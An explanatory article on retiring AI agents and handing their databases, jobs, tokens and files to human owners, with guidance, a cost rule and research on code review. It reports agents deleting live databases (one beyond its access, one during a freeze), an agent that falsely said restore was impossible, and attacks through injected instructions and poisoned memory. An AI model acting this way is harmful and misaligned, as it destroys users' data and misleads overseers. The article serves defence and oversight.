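# Handing AI-agent-created resources to human owners before a reset

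## Why a reset conflicts with keeping an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on outside systems. The model reads its instructions, calls a tool such as a command line or a cloud provider's interface, reads the result and chooses the next call, for anywhere from minutes to weeks. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online login, similarly counts systems that act on a model's decisions as agents and excludes chatbots that only produce text. Agents are now common in large companies. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* reports that the consultancy KPMG put adoption at 53% in the second quarter of 2026 among more than 200 senior leaders of US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue.

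Agents that run for a long time leave things behind. Take a hypothetical finance team that gave an agent several weeks of work. The team asked for three things, and the agent made five:

- a web dashboard;
- a 100 MB database in Postgres, a widely used open-source database program;
- a nightly report, which calls a language model with a stored prompt;
- an access token, which nobody asked for;
- a notes file, which nobody asked for either.

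Agents already create everything in this list. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described agents that built complete web applications over several hours. The applications had a database and, because the engineer had asked for AI features, a built-in call to Claude. InfoQ (2026) covered the work in April.

Each of the five items is a resource, meaning anything the agent created that outlives its session. A resource's "owner" means both the account that can change, share or delete it and the person who answers for it. With human work, the account usually belongs to that person, but an agent may create a database from its own account without anyone having agreed to look after it.

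A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that a system accepts as proof of identity. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that any person or program holding a long-lived access key can use it, no matter who first received it, so the proof can be weak.

A reset ends an agent's run and starts again without the old agent's context (the text the model reads at each step), memory (whatever the agent stored for later sessions), access or running processes. The teardown is the part of a reset that removes the processes, credentials and cloud resources the agent created outside its context. Closing the session does not remove them. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, lists what can continue after someone stops an agent, including tasks it delegated to another agent, actions it scheduled, programs it launched and saved instructions that other software still reads.

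### Why operators reset agents

Operators, the people or organisations that run agents, at first had a performance reason to reset them. Models lose track of a long task as their context fills up, and Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began wrapping up work early when it approached what it took to be its limit. Summarising the earlier conversation so that the same agent could continue did not fix this. Clearing the context and starting a fresh agent did, provided the fresh agent received a file with the previous agent's state and the next steps. This reason has since weakened. The early wrapping-up disappeared with the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as having become "dead weight". They were also narrower than a full reset, because the handoff file deliberately carried state across.

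The stronger reasons for a reset concern safety, and they come from what an agent accumulates. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, explain why an agent that forgets is easier to trust. If nothing survives from one task to the next, an operator only has to check that the current task's prompt is clean and its tool calls are authorised. Once the agent carries state forward, that check is no longer enough. A summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the agent's memory search ranks it higher. A cached credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to expire. The survey's definition of state includes memory, task lists, permissions, triggers for future action and commitments to outsiders. Ding and colleagues also found that researchers have worked much more on accumulating and retrieving such state than on repairing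 it or giving it up.

Ordinary errors in an agent's memory can also prompt a reset. Agents often shorten their memory by summarising it, and they lose detail each time they summarise the summaries. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) treats this as "semantic drift" and estimates it as the distance between numerical representations of the agent's current memory and a reference ledger of true facts. An operator without such a ledger can't measure drift this way, and deleting the memory then looks like the simplest repair. Agents can also store bad habits. An agent may find a convoluted workaround for a simple call, save it as the way to do the job and never look for a better one. Bias that accumulates in the memory can also pull the agent's behaviour away from its original instructions.

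Outsiders can write into an agent's standing state too. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) covers attacks through Skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents. A malicious Skill can insert lines into the instruction files that an agent reads at startup, and the agent has no way to tell them from lines the user wrote. The inserted lines survive the session and, in most cases, the removal of the Skill. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, judges that attacks on standing state have already happened outside the laboratory. It cites an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini whose effect on behaviour appeared long after the first interaction.

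A more speculative worry is that a model could develop a harmful goal that nobody planted. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how a model that behaves well in tests before release might adopt such a goal in some rare situation during real use, and how the goal might then reach other copies of the model through shared code or memory files. Redwood rated this as quite unlikely for the models of the time, because they were bad at planning and concealing their actions, but expected the risk to grow as those abilities improved. The transmission step, at least, is feasible. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) showed in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that an ordinary agent can act on a goal that a deliberately misaligned agent left in its memory.

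An agent accumulates access as well as memory. NIST observes that giving an agent long-lived keys is often the fastest way to get a prototype running, which may explain why such keys are still around months later. A stolen key can cause damage well beyond the service it opens. Anthropic's engineers warn that an attacker who obtains an agent's tokens can use them to start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to those sessions. The engineers addressed this by keeping the tokens outside the environment where the agent's code runs, so the agent never handles them. An agent built that way leaves less to clean up, but many operators will face agents that held their keys directly.

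An old summary, an edited instruction file or a leftover token can each serve as a continuity channel, a route by which the state, instructions or access of an agent before a reset can influence an agent after it. The later agent, called the successor agent, often runs on the same model. A reset that leaves such a channel open changes less than the operator thinks.

### What deleting and keeping each cost

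These reasons give operators a case for deleting everything the agent touched. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends a broad rollback, including memories, summaries, skills, permissions, cached plans, shared files and outputs in external systems. It notes that earlier studies motivate this scope but don't prove it necessary. If operators adopt it, a thorough reset will extend to the agent's deliverables.

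The finance team would then lose the dashboard, the report and the database. If the database holds the only copy of some figures, no successor agent can rebuild them. Full deletion also hurts safety because it destroys the evidence of what went wrong, so the same survey recommends isolating suspect state and recording where it came from before anyone erases it.

Keeping everything is easier on the day of a reset, but the problems it causes come later and are harder to see. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published an addendum on agents to its AI technical standard on 4 June. The introduction lists "lingering access" and "unintended agent activity" among the results of failing to decommission an agent's resources in time. People complain the morning after a dashboard disappears, but a forgotten token causes no trouble until someone uses it. An operator who responds mainly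 to complaints will therefore tend to keep too much.

Dividing the resources into wanted and unwanted ones is of limited help, because the same resource can be both somebody's work and a possible continuity channel. For example, a report that people read every morning may run with the agent's own access, and it may send a language model a prompt that the agent wrote. The operator needs to hand over such a resource by moving it to a human owner and removing the agent's access to it. If the operator only moves it, the old agent keeps its access to a system that now looks as if it belongs to a person.

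### Guidance that requires both

South's whitepaper describes how an organisation should retire an agent, treating it as a non-human employee who is leaving. Administrators first delete the agent's identity in the organisation's central login system, which invalidates the credentials tied to it. Ideally they do this with a delete command in SCIM, a standard protocol for creating and removing accounts. The login system then notifies connected services through the Shared Signals Framework protocol so that they remove the agent from their access lists. Finally, the organisation must ensure that any stateful resources the agent owns, meaning those that hold data, are "securely transferred or decommissioned". South warns that failing to do this leaves a persistent backdoor and exploitable data, and may cause trouble with auditors.

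The whitepaper names one protocol for deleting the identity and another for announcing the deletion, but no procedure for transferring resources. It gives no test for choosing between transfer and decommissioning, and it does not specify who should receive a resource or what that person should check. The order of the steps also matters, because a job that runs under the agent's identity may stop when administrators delete that identity, even if the organisation meant to keep the job. The whitepaper's list of best practices includes ownership transfer among the events that organisations should automate with standards such as SCIM, but again gives no steps.

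The Australian standard is more detailed about planning but has a similar gap. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's addendum, agencies must shut down an agent's processes, decommission its data and memory, and ensure that the tools, logs and resources unique to it are "properly removed or repurposed". The addendum builds on the agency's older *Statement 41*, which covers AI systems in general. *Statement 41* requires agencies to terminate cloud services so that no data remains, but also to identify components for reuse, disconnect or reconfigure them, and keep compliance records. "Disconnect or reconfigure" is the closest the standard comes to describing a handover, and it doesn't specify whose access to remove or how to confirm the removal.

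A second rule favours preservation. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40* requires a plan that identifies which components an agency will shut down, disable, reuse or repurpose, with reasons. It also requires notice to the people affected and an impact analysis covering dependencies and what is needed to keep services running. An agency that followed this rule would probably discover, before deleting an agent's database, that a finance team depended on it. The rule does not cover how to keep the database while cutting the agent off.

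Part of the difficulty is that the standard covers the retirement of an AI system, and it is hard to apply to an agent's deliverables. A server that hosts the agent is plainly a resource dedicated to the system, but a dashboard that the agent built for accountants is a product of the system and has its own users. Whether the dashboard is a resource "unique to" the agent is open to interpretation. An agency could read the phrase strictly and delete the dashboard, or read it loosely and never examine it. The addendum's governance rules require agencies to identify human accountability for decisions resulting from agentic systems, and they suggest assigning a person to answer for an agent's behaviour and outcomes. That helps while the agent is running, but it does not by itself give each surviving resource an owner after the agent is gone.

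Lu comes closer to specifying the order of steps, but for shutting down agents during safety tests. If a service must continue, Lu's rule is that a trusted replacement takes over before the agent stops. This rule is easy to apply when the agent only operated a service that other people had built, because they can assign another operator. When the agent built the service itself, the obvious replacement is the agent's own work, and someone has to determine whether to trust it.

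## Sorting the agent's resources into keep, rebuild, archive and delete

The operator starts from an inventory of the agent's resources and answers four questions about each item:

- Is there a record, written by a person, that someone asked for it?
- Who uses it now?
- Will a named person accept it?
- Does it still need the agent, or any model, in order to run?

The record has to come from a person, for example in an email, a ticket or a chat message, because an agent's summary of a request only shows how the agent interpreted it. A request can also cover things it doesn't mention, such as storage for the data behind a requested dashboard. To find out who uses an item, the operator checks the access logs and then talks to the people who appear in them. The question of whether a resource needs the agent also covers the resource's inputs. A database will run without the agent, but it will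 stop getting new figures if the agent used to copy them in every morning.

The operator keeps a resource and transfers it unchanged if a person asked for it or relies on it, a named person will accept it, and it runs without the agent or any model. The new owner reviews the contents before accepting. If a resource is wanted and has a willing owner but needs the agent or a model to run, someone rebuilds it from the human request, not from the agent's description of what it built. If there is no written request, the new owner writes one first. The operator deletes a resource that nobody asked for, uses or will accept, provided it holds no data or evidence that anyone could need. Everything else goes into an archive, where it no longer runs and no agent can reach it, but a person can restore it.

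Resources with conflicting answers also belong in the archive, such as a page that people open every day but nobody will agree to be responsible for. The operator can announce a shutdown date, stop the page on that date, and wait until a reader takes it on or the team finds it can manage without it.

### The precedent of departing staff

Employers already have rules for a similar problem, which arises when someone's employment ends. Control PS-4 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security requirements, requires the organisation to disable the person's access within a period that it sets, revoke their credentials, hold an exit interview and recover security-related property. The organisation must also "retain access to organizational information and systems formerly controlled by terminated individual". FedRAMP's *Personnel Security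 (PS)*, a US government page, reproduces this wording from a version of the catalogue that NIST last modified in May 2026.

In its commentary, NIST accepts that an exit interview may be impossible, for instance when someone is ill or has abandoned the job, and the other steps go ahead without it. An operator can likewise ask the agent what it made, but should be able to finish sorting without an answer. NIST also suggests that organisations sometimes disable an account before telling the person they are leaving. For an agent, this means removing its ability to change or delete resources before anyone starts sorting them.

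PS-4 leaves the details to each organisation. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *PS-4 Personnel Termination* sets a limit of 72 hours after a person's last day. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Maintaining User Accounts* has agencies preserve a departing user's files in case someone needs them later, and arrange access with that user's manager. If the person who requested an agent's work has since left, their manager is a sensible person to ask about it too.

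The analogy is weaker on quality. An employer usually has some idea whether a former accountant's spreadsheets were any good, and most spreadsheets do nothing until someone opens them. An agent's scheduled job keeps running, and nobody may ever have read its code.

### Why the agent's own list is not enough

The agent's list of what it created is a useful start, but it is only as reliable as the memory it comes from. Agents can also be wrong about which resources are theirs, and in at least one case this mistake destroyed a live system.

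Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes moving a website to Amazon's cloud in February 2026 using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform tracks the resources it manages in a state file. That file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform treated his existing systems as missing and began creating them again. He interrupted it and asked the agent to identify the new duplicates so that he could delete only those. The agent reported that it had identified them and was deleting them.

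Meanwhile, Grigorev copied over the old state file, and the agent unpacked it over the current one without his noticing. The old file listed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, his course platform. The agent then switched to Terraform's destroy command on the grounds that this would be cleaner. Terraform deleted the platform, including its automatic backups and a database holding two and a half years of student submissions. Amazon's support staff found a copy that was not visible in Grigorev's account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small setup mistake that led the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run such commands and for trusting backups he had not fully tested.

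The agent may well have identified the duplicates correctly at first. The deletion went wrong because the agent later worked from a different list, which nobody had compared with the original.

A second loss followed in April, when an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor wiped the data of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found a token on the user's machine that gave access to the entire Railway account, and used it to delete a storage volume in an attempt to fix an unrelated problem. The agent explained afterwards that it had guessed instead of verifying, according to TechSpot's *AI coding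 agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The OECD entry lists "significant data loss" among the effects, but Railway reports that it has since recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back.

Agents can also be wrong about whether a deletion is final. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and that Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The agent told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's documentation described the restore feature.

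None of these cases involved a reset, but in Grigorev's the agent was cleaning up resources it had created, which is also the task before a reset. He no longer lets agents execute Terraform commands. He reads every plan and runs each destructive command himself.

The operator should therefore build the inventory from the systems that hold the resources, using the cloud provider's list of servers and databases, the scheduler's list of jobs and each service's list of active tokens, and then compare it with the agent's list. Any item that appears in only one of the two needs attention. If only the agent listed it, it may be in an account that the operator doesn't know about.

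Logs may not show whether an employee or an agent created a resource. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a survey commissioned by the company Aembit, 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. An agent that worked under an employee's login will probably appear in the log as that employee. The record of the request can also be misleading, because an agent with access to someone's mailbox or ticket account can write in that person's name. Asking the person directly settles the question in a few minutes.

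### Idle resources and forgotten access

A job that people still need can look unused if it runs only a few times a year. Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix advises in IT Brew that operators audit an agent's last 60 days of activity before retiring it, but an audit that short can miss a quarterly report. Finance teams have plenty of quarterly work, so their audits should cover at least one full quarter, and preferably a year.

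Leaving idle resources in place appears to be a common mistake. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises a report by Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days, but they kept their credentials and connections. Outsiders could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook, a web address that triggers a program without checking who is calling. The 180-day figure is the better estimate of neglect, because the 60-day figure probably includes a few agents that run quarterly and that people still want.

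Arrakis is a security vendor reporting on its own customers, who are not a random sample of companies. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, suggests the same neglect. Only 21% of its respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 82% of organisations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. The survey has a similar weakness. The Alliance collected 418 responses online in January 2026, and Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

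Under NIST's control for human accounts, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-2(3): Disable Accounts*, organisations disable, rather than delete, accounts that have been inactive for a set period or no longer belong to any individual. TAMU-CC's *AC-2(3) Account Management* sets the period at 180 days and allows 24 hours to act. If Arrakis's customers had applied the 180-day limit to their agents, they would have disabled 44% of them. The ownership condition is also useful for an agent's resources, because it justifies stopping a resource that has no owner even if it is still active.

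### A cost rule for deleting or keeping

The four questions settle most items. For the rest, it helps to compare the expected cost of deleting with the expected cost of keeping:

- Deleting costs w × R, where w is the chance that someone wants the item and R is the cost of losing it.
- Keeping costs C + q × H, where C is the cost of reviewing the item, q is the chance that it contains a hidden problem and H is the harm that the problem would do.

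The operator keeps the item if C + q × H is smaller than w × R. R includes both the price of rebuilding the item and the days without it. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that staff who relied on an AI system may no longer be able to do its work themselves.

The table applies the rule to the finance team's five items. All the figures are illustrative, and H is $50,000 throughout.

| Item | w | R | Cost of deleting | C | q | Cost of keeping | Outcome |
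|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | 0.95 | $6,000 | $5,700 | $800 | 0.01 | $1,300 | Transfer as it is |
| Database | 0.95 | $30,000 | $28,500 | $1,000 | 0.01 | $1,500 | Transfer as it is |
| Nightly report | 0.9 | $4,000 | $3,600 | $600 | 0.01 | $1,100 | Rebuild the prompt, transfer the rest |
| Access token | 0.05 | $500 | $25 | $100 | 0.05 | $2,600 | Delete |
| Notes file | 0.2 | $300 | $60 | $200 | 0.05 | $2,700 | Stop and archive |

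The dashboard is the simplest case. The team has the email asking for it, accountants open it daily, the head of the team will take it on, and it displays figures without calling a model. The same is true of the database, but its R is much higher because some of its figures exist nowhere else.

For the nightly report, deleting costs 0.9 × $4,000 = $3,600 and keeping costs $600 + 0.01 × $50,000 = $1,100, so the report stays. But it needs a model to run and its stored prompt may be the agent's work, so by the four questions, it should be rebuilt. The expected harm from hidden problems is $500, so a rebuild that costs more than that on top of the review can't pay for itself, even if it removes every problem. Writing a new prompt from the team's original request is cheap enough, but rewriting the entire job isn't. If q were 0.05 instead of 0.01, the limit would rise to $2,500.

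Nobody asked for the access token, and it is worth little because a service can issue another. But the operator needs to check whether any wanted item uses it to log in. If the nightly report does, w rises to about 0.9 and deleting the token costs $450, which is still far below $2,600. The decision is still to delete it, but the report needs a new credential first.

The notes file is also unrequested, but it might explain how the dashboard works, or what went wrong if something did. In the table, keeping the file means leaving it where a successor agent could read it, and archiving avoids that danger. If storage costs $20, fetching the file costs a person $50, and there is a 0.2 chance that someone will need it, the expected cost of archiving is $20 + 0.2 × $50 = $30, about half the cost of deletion.

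### The figure nobody knows

Operators can estimate w from requests and logs, R from past outages and C from salaries. Nobody knows q, because no published rate exists for hidden problems in the things that agents build. The nearest figures measure weaknesses in the agents themselves, so they don't give the chance that a dashboard an agent built will ever do harm. Arrakis found at least one unsecured trigger on 22.9% of the agents it examined, and 19% had keys that never expired written into their configuration.

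An operator can get around part of this by asking how large q would have to be to change the decision. Setting the two costs equal gives a break-even value of (w × R − C) / H. This is ($3,600 − $600) / $50,000, or 6%, for the nightly report, just under 10% for the dashboard and 55% for the database. An operator who is unsure whether q is 1% or 3% can therefore keep all three. The token and the notes file have no break-even value because reviewing either one costs more than losing it.

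The result is more sensitive to H. If a compromised report could cause $500,000 of harm, for example because it can make payments, the break-even value of q falls to 0.6%, below the assumed 1%. Keeping the report would then cost $5,600, against $3,600 for deleting it. The operator should find out what the resource can access before arguing about q. Reducing its permissions lowers H and could make it worth keeping again.

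### Stopping before deleting

Both sides of the rule depend on the decision being final. A reversible stop, which switches a resource off but preserves it, changes the calculation because a mistake no longer incurs R.

Suppose a second report costs the same as the nightly one, but nobody can find the request for it and the logs are unclear, so w is only 0.2. Deleting it has an expected cost of 0.2 × $4,000 = $800, and keeping it costs $1,100. Suppose also that stopping and storing it costs $20. If its users turn out to want it, a few days without it costs them $200, and after they complain the operator reviews and restores it for the usual $1,100. The expected cost of stopping first is then $20 + 0.2 × ($200 + $1,100) = $280. With these figures, stopping first is the cheapest choice for any w between about 1% and 83%. The original nightly report, at 90%, is just above that range, so the team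 can go straight to the review.

If nobody complains during the stop, that is also evidence that nobody wants the report. If nine out of ten people who want it would notice its absence in that time, silence lowers the chance that someone wants it from 20% to about 2.4%, and deleting it then costs about $100. If the stop is so short that only half of them would notice, the chance falls only to 11%. The stop should therefore last longer than the longest gap between uses, which for a quarterly report means more than three months.

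Hosting companies' built-in undo periods are much shorter. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that storage volumes deleted through its API would remain recoverable for 48 hours, as those deleted through its web dashboard already did. Abdelwahab summarises the design principle as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast. Forty-eight hours is enough to catch a runaway script on a weekday, but a volume deleted on Friday evening is gone by Sunday evening, before the finance team returns to work.

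An operator should also test recovery using the same deletion method as the clean-up. Earlier in April, a Railway customer deleted a volume through the API and asked Railway to restore it. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the recovery period applied only to deletions made in the web dashboard. According to another thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, Railway freezes a deleted volume and emails a restoration link to the workspace's administrators. If the agent set up the workspace with its own email address, the link might reach nobody.

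Practitioners disagree about how much to retain. In IT Brew, Bourgault recommends deactivating an agent without fully removing it, archiving its prompts, knowledge articles and guardrails, and being ready to bring it back quickly. In the same article, Will Pocknell, a cybersecurity director at the technology firm Insight, describes cleaning up every artifact until it is almost as if the agent had never existed. Bourgault is mainly concerned with outages and Pocknell with leftover access, so an operator can largely satisfy both by archiving the material for a fixed period where no agent can read it, then deleting it. The archive should serve people who need to look something up or restore a single resource, because bringing back the agent itself would undo the reset.

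An archive only limits the harm from a mistaken deletion if it works and isn't deleted along with the original. In both the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, the backups disappeared with the live data. Grigorev now keeps copies outside Terraform's control. Every night, an automated job restores the latest backup into a new database and runs a simple query to check that the data is readable. It then stops that database without deleting it, so he pays for storage but not for computing. An operator can run the same restore test once on each archived database before deleting the original.

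Credentials are the exception to archiving, because a stored copy of a working key is as dangerous as the original. Instead, the operator disables the key at the service that issued it, if the service allows that, and sees what stops working. Disabling can be reversed if something still needs the key. After the waiting period, the operator revokes it permanently.

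## Reviewing a resource before a person accepts it

Once the operator has decided to keep a resource, it still has to pass a review gate, a check that comes before a person accepts ownership of it. The reviewer should be able to answer five questions:

- What does the resource do, and is that what somebody asked for?
- What does it connect to?
- What starts it?
- Which secrets does it hold?
- Which text in it will a language model read?

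A reviewer has to use judgement to decide whether a resource does what somebody asked for. Its connections, triggers and secrets are easier to identify, because the hosting company, the database and the scheduler can list most of them.

Language models can't reliably separate the data they read from the instructions they should follow. A sentence in a "customer notes" column triggers nothing while only people read it, but a model may follow it as an instruction once a job pastes the column into a prompt. The reviewer therefore has to trace stored text to any model that reads it.

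### Checks for each type of resource

A deployment is a program that a hosting company keeps running, such as a web dashboard. The reviewer first finds the source code of the running version and makes sure a copy exists outside the agent's workspace. The reviewer checks the settings as carefully as the code, because hosting services usually pass secrets to a program through environment variables, which are named values set outside the code, and a start command can download and run further code. The reviewer also lists every web address the program responds to, including any that don't require a login, and every outside service it calls. Some programs contain their own timers, so a dashboard may do nightly work that doesn't appear in any scheduler. Running a copy with outgoing connections blocked will often reveal calls that the reviewer missed in the code.

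A database can also contain programs, such as stored functions in Postgres. A trigger runs a function automatically when, for example, someone adds or changes a row. An agent may have written a trigger to keep a total up to date, but a trigger can also copy each new row into a table that an outside account can read. Postgres functions marked SECURITY DEFINER run with the permissions of the account that owns them, whoever calls them. If the agent's account owns one, the function will run with the agent's permissions for as long as it exists.

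The reviewer can print these definitions without any data by running pg_dump, Postgres's export tool, with its schema-only option. The printout leaves out the database's user accounts, so the reviewer needs to list those separately. The reviewer should also look for links to other databases and for schedules in the pg_cron extension, which stores them as rows in a table. The reviewer then notes every free-text column and finds out whether a model reads it.

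For a scheduled job, the reviewer records the exact command, the schedule and the run-as identity (the account whose permissions the job uses). If the command fetches a script from a web address and runs it, whoever controls that address can change what the job does after the review, so the reviewer should save a fixed copy of the script and point the job at that. If the job calls a model, the reviewer needs to see the complete prompt the model receives, including any text the job inserts at each run.

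Office documents can contain macros, formulas that fetch data from other files, and white text on a white background. Copying the contents into a plain text file exposes the white text but may drop comments, so the reviewer opens the comments separately. Files with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md need the closest reading because coding agents load them as instructions.

For every resource type, the reviewer notes the name and location of each secret but not its value, because a value copied into the review notes could be stolen from there too.

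### Who should review

The person who asked for a resource knows best what it should do, but may also want it working soon. If that person will own it, a colleague should review it, and the owner should read the review before accepting the resource.

Data on permission prompts suggest that people approve too much when they are busy and get many prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests to run commands. Most of those commands were probably harmless. To test how people respond to a dangerous one, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

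The testers were not working on their own code and had little at stake, so the 13.6% may be too low for people protecting their own systems. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. That check judges commands as an agent issues them and doesn't inspect what the agent has already built. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves.

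The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. A plan is a single decision about a whole piece of work, which may be why people examine it more carefully. An operator can make resource reviews similar by giving the reviewer one resource at a time, with its connections and secrets already listed. A reviewer given fifty resources in one afternoon would probably check each one less carefully, as people do with permission prompts.

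The agent should not review its own work. The usual reason given is that it would repeat its own mistakes, though reviewing in a fresh conversation made little measured difference in one study. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The model that wrote the material scored 27.1% when it reviewed in the same conversation and 28.6% in a fresh one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The score combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were right. A second pass in the same conversation scored only 21.7%.

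The stronger argument against having the agent review its own resource is that a reset often happens because the agent's state may be unsound. If a planted instruction led the agent to add a hidden connection, it could also lead the agent to omit that connection from its review. A fresh session of the same model at least doesn't start with the old agent's memory.

Published descriptions of agent systems give little help with organising a review. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents, including 46 research papers. Of the 63, 40 clearly showed which tools the agent used, and 37 clearly described records of its actions. Only 6 made clear when a check takes place relative to the action it is meant to control, and only 4 showed that whoever validates the work is independent of the agent that did it. One person did most of the coding, and the sample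 was not random. The systems may also have controls that the documents leave out, so the counts reflect what outsiders can learn, including operators who want to copy an established procedure.

Shi and DiFranzo argue that such documents should state who or what validates the work, what evidence the validator receives, how it differs from what the agent relied on, and what happens if the check fails. An operator can answer the same points in writing before a review starts. The evidence matters most in a handover because the agent's own summary is usually the easiest thing to read. For code, Shi and DiFranzo suggest having a human check the actual changes instead of that summary.

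### How many flaws people find

*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites OWASP's view that secure code review is probably the most effective single technique for finding security bugs early in development. Controlled studies suggest that even good reviewers miss many of them.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review code with two planted security flaws. One flaw wrote sensitive user data into an error message, and the other protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break quickly. Among the 33 participants who received no special instructions, one (3%) found the first flaw and seven (21%) found the second. Among the 41 who were only told to look for security problems, 46% found the first and 61% found the second. Two other groups received the same instruction plus a security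 checklist, which for one group covered exactly the flaws in that code. Neither group did significantly better than the one with the instruction alone.

A reviewer's brief should therefore say explicitly that the resource may contain a security flaw. Braz and colleagues' result also suggests that a long list of coding mistakes may not help much. The checks by type are instead meant to get the reviewer to open things, such as a database's triggers, that would otherwise never appear on the screen. Participants in the experiment already had all the relevant code in front of them, yet about half of those looking for security problems missed the first flaw.

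In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants judged a proposed correction to a piece of code. They accepted wrong corrections more often when the code was complex. Telling them that the correction came from an AI or a person had no statistically supported effect.

That last finding doesn't fit well with what reviewers say they would do. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague reviews before they go in. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block a change written by an AI, against 19.4% for one written by a person. They were also about twice as likely to name unclear ownership as a reason to pause on an AI-written change (29.3% against 14.6%). Because the survey measured intentions and the experiment measured decisions,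 a "made by an agent" label is probably not enough to make a reviewer careful.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in open-source projects had received no review. Of the reviewed pull requests, 59% were reviewed only by AI, 10% only by humans, and the rest by both. People therefore reviewed about 16% of the total.

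The comparison with human authors is less one-sided than those figures suggest. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, a person reviewed about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans'. But about a quarter of the human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as "fix this", compared with under 2% of those on the humans' work. A record of a past review is therefore worth opening, so the operator can check whether a person examined the code or just gave an agent its next task.

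A proper review of agent-written code may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

### Review by another model

A model can read a dashboard's entire source code in minutes, and the best ones now find many of the bugs that people find. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past code changes from open-source projects, each with a bug that a person had later confirmed. The best reviewer, which ran on Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs when only its top five comments were counted. It cost about $3 and took about ten minutes per change. The best model from February caught 47.7%.

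The human reviewers in this data caught 50% of the bugs because Yang and colleagues took half of them from those that reviewers had spotted and half from those they had missed. The more useful figure is the 82.1% that humans and the best AI reviewer caught together, which shows that each found bugs the other missed. The test leaves out bugs that nobody has found, and a deliberately hidden backdoor might well be one of them.

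Several of the conditions that hurt the AI reviewers' performance are typical of a handover. The reviewers did worse on large changes, and a whole dashboard is in effect one large change. They also did worse when the bug was not visible in the changed lines and finding it required knowledge of the rest of the project. On 800 changes from a company's private code, performance dropped by up to 25.5%. The reviewers seldom ran the code (the best one did so in under 10% of its steps), and they sometimes believed misleading descriptions or comments. An operator can reduce some of these problems by withholding the old agent's explanations from the reviewing model and telling it to run the program in an isolated copy.

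*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on mistakes that were harder to catch. The models reviewed 90 agent-written fixes to Django, a program for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. The best setting still accepted 45% of the wrong fixes, though it rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones. Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 it is debatable whether the original problem report required the behaviour that the stricter test checked for. With those 32 removed, too few fixes remained to show that more effort helped. Effort did clearly matter in one way, however. At the lowest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 recorded no reasoning in 18 of its 90 reviews, and it approved all 18 of those fixes.

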